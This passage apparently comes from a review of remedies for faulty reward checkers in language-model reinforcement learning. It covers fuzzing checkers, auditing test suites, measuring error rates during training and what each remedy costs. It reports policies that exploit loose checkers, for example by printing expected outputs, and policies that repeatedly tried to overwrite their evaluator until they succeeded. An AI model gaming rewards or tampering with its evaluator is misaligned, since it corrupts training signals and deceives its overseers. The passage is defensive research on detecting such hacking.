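The method was tested only on summarisation and short chat requests, and it may not transfer well to reasoning. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the policy makes every token 1% more likely, the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 10⁴³ for 10,000. Weights for long chains of thought would therefore need even heavier flattening, which would remove most of the correction. Reweighting also cannot add examples that the old data lack. If the starting policy never wrote an empty reply, for instance, reweighting its responses cannot train the reward model to score one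 correctly.

### Testing the checker before the run

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* tests reward checkers with fuzzing, a standard method of testing software by running it on many generated inputs. A program alters responses in ways that should fool a weak checker, such as adding a contradictory answer or printing the expected output instead of computing it. It then runs a loose and a strict version of the checker on them. A response that only the loose version accepts points to a likely fault. The tests run on an ordinary computer without a GPU.

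The paper's deliberately faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong maths responses, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests to an outside program) and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Adding checks one at a time showed which mattered most. For tool calls, checking the argument values cut wrong acceptances from 374 to 187 out of 500. For code, no longer counting printed text as a correct result cut them from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests removed the rest.

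Applying the same method to existing software gave less clear results. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is a fault depends on whether the developer wants to require a marked answer. jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. A developer therefore also needs to check how many responses a checker can process and how many correct ones it accepts.

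Fuzzing finds only the kinds of fault that its designer thinks to test, and a policy may write responses quite different from those the fuzzer generates. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* did not train a language model against any of the checkers. Testing the checker on the policy's own samples covers part of this gap. Using 16 programs per problem, Zhang predicted fairly well where leaky tests would reward wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

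Such repairs can be cheap, but they need checking. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In the same work, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were faulty and rejected a known correct solution. Adding them unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

### Measuring the error during training

Staleness is a change in the reward's error rate, so a test before the run, which gives only the starting rate, can't detect it. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting an oracle reward alongside the training reward, and results for both the best and the final checkpoint.

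Few researchers measure error rates during a run, and almost all published rates come from fixed sets of outputs. Zhang's runs are an exception. Measurements during those runs showed no growth in the share of wrongly accepted programs, which a test on the starting policy alone could not have shown.

It is useful to measure repeatedly during training, because hacking can start suddenly. In Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles, the faulty checker gave nearly the right rewards until about step 250. A single check that finds no hacking is not conclusive, since Gupta and Joshi describe policies that tried to overwrite their evaluator, failed, returned to honest attempts and later succeeded in overwriting it.

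### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Information needed beyond the faulty reward | Amount in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing before the run | A stricter checker or labelled test cases | No GPU |
| Auditing test suites before the run | A more thorough test suite | 16 sampled programs per problem |
| Audit correction | Correctness labels for some accepted responses | 72 audits for 320 responses |
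| Perfect checker on some steps | Correctness labels for whole batches | 10% to 50% of steps |
| Correction for false negatives | A second verifier | About 10% of rejected responses |
| Reweighted reward model | The original labels and both policies' probabilities for those responses | One retraining per 100,000 responses |

The cost of each trusted label matters more than the number of labels. In the arithmetic and digit tasks, a program produces them at almost no cost, but a developer with such a program would use it as the reward. Trusted labels are expensive on the tasks where developers must rely on imperfect verifiers. In a run of 128,000 responses where the policy passes nearly every time, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses means about 32,000 audits. Human experts probably could not do that many. A stronger model could, but it would make errors of its own.

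Researchers also do not know how well the remedies work outside the settings they were developed in. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, including those that hardened a judge. Each covered a single task or a few models, and no method had been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.
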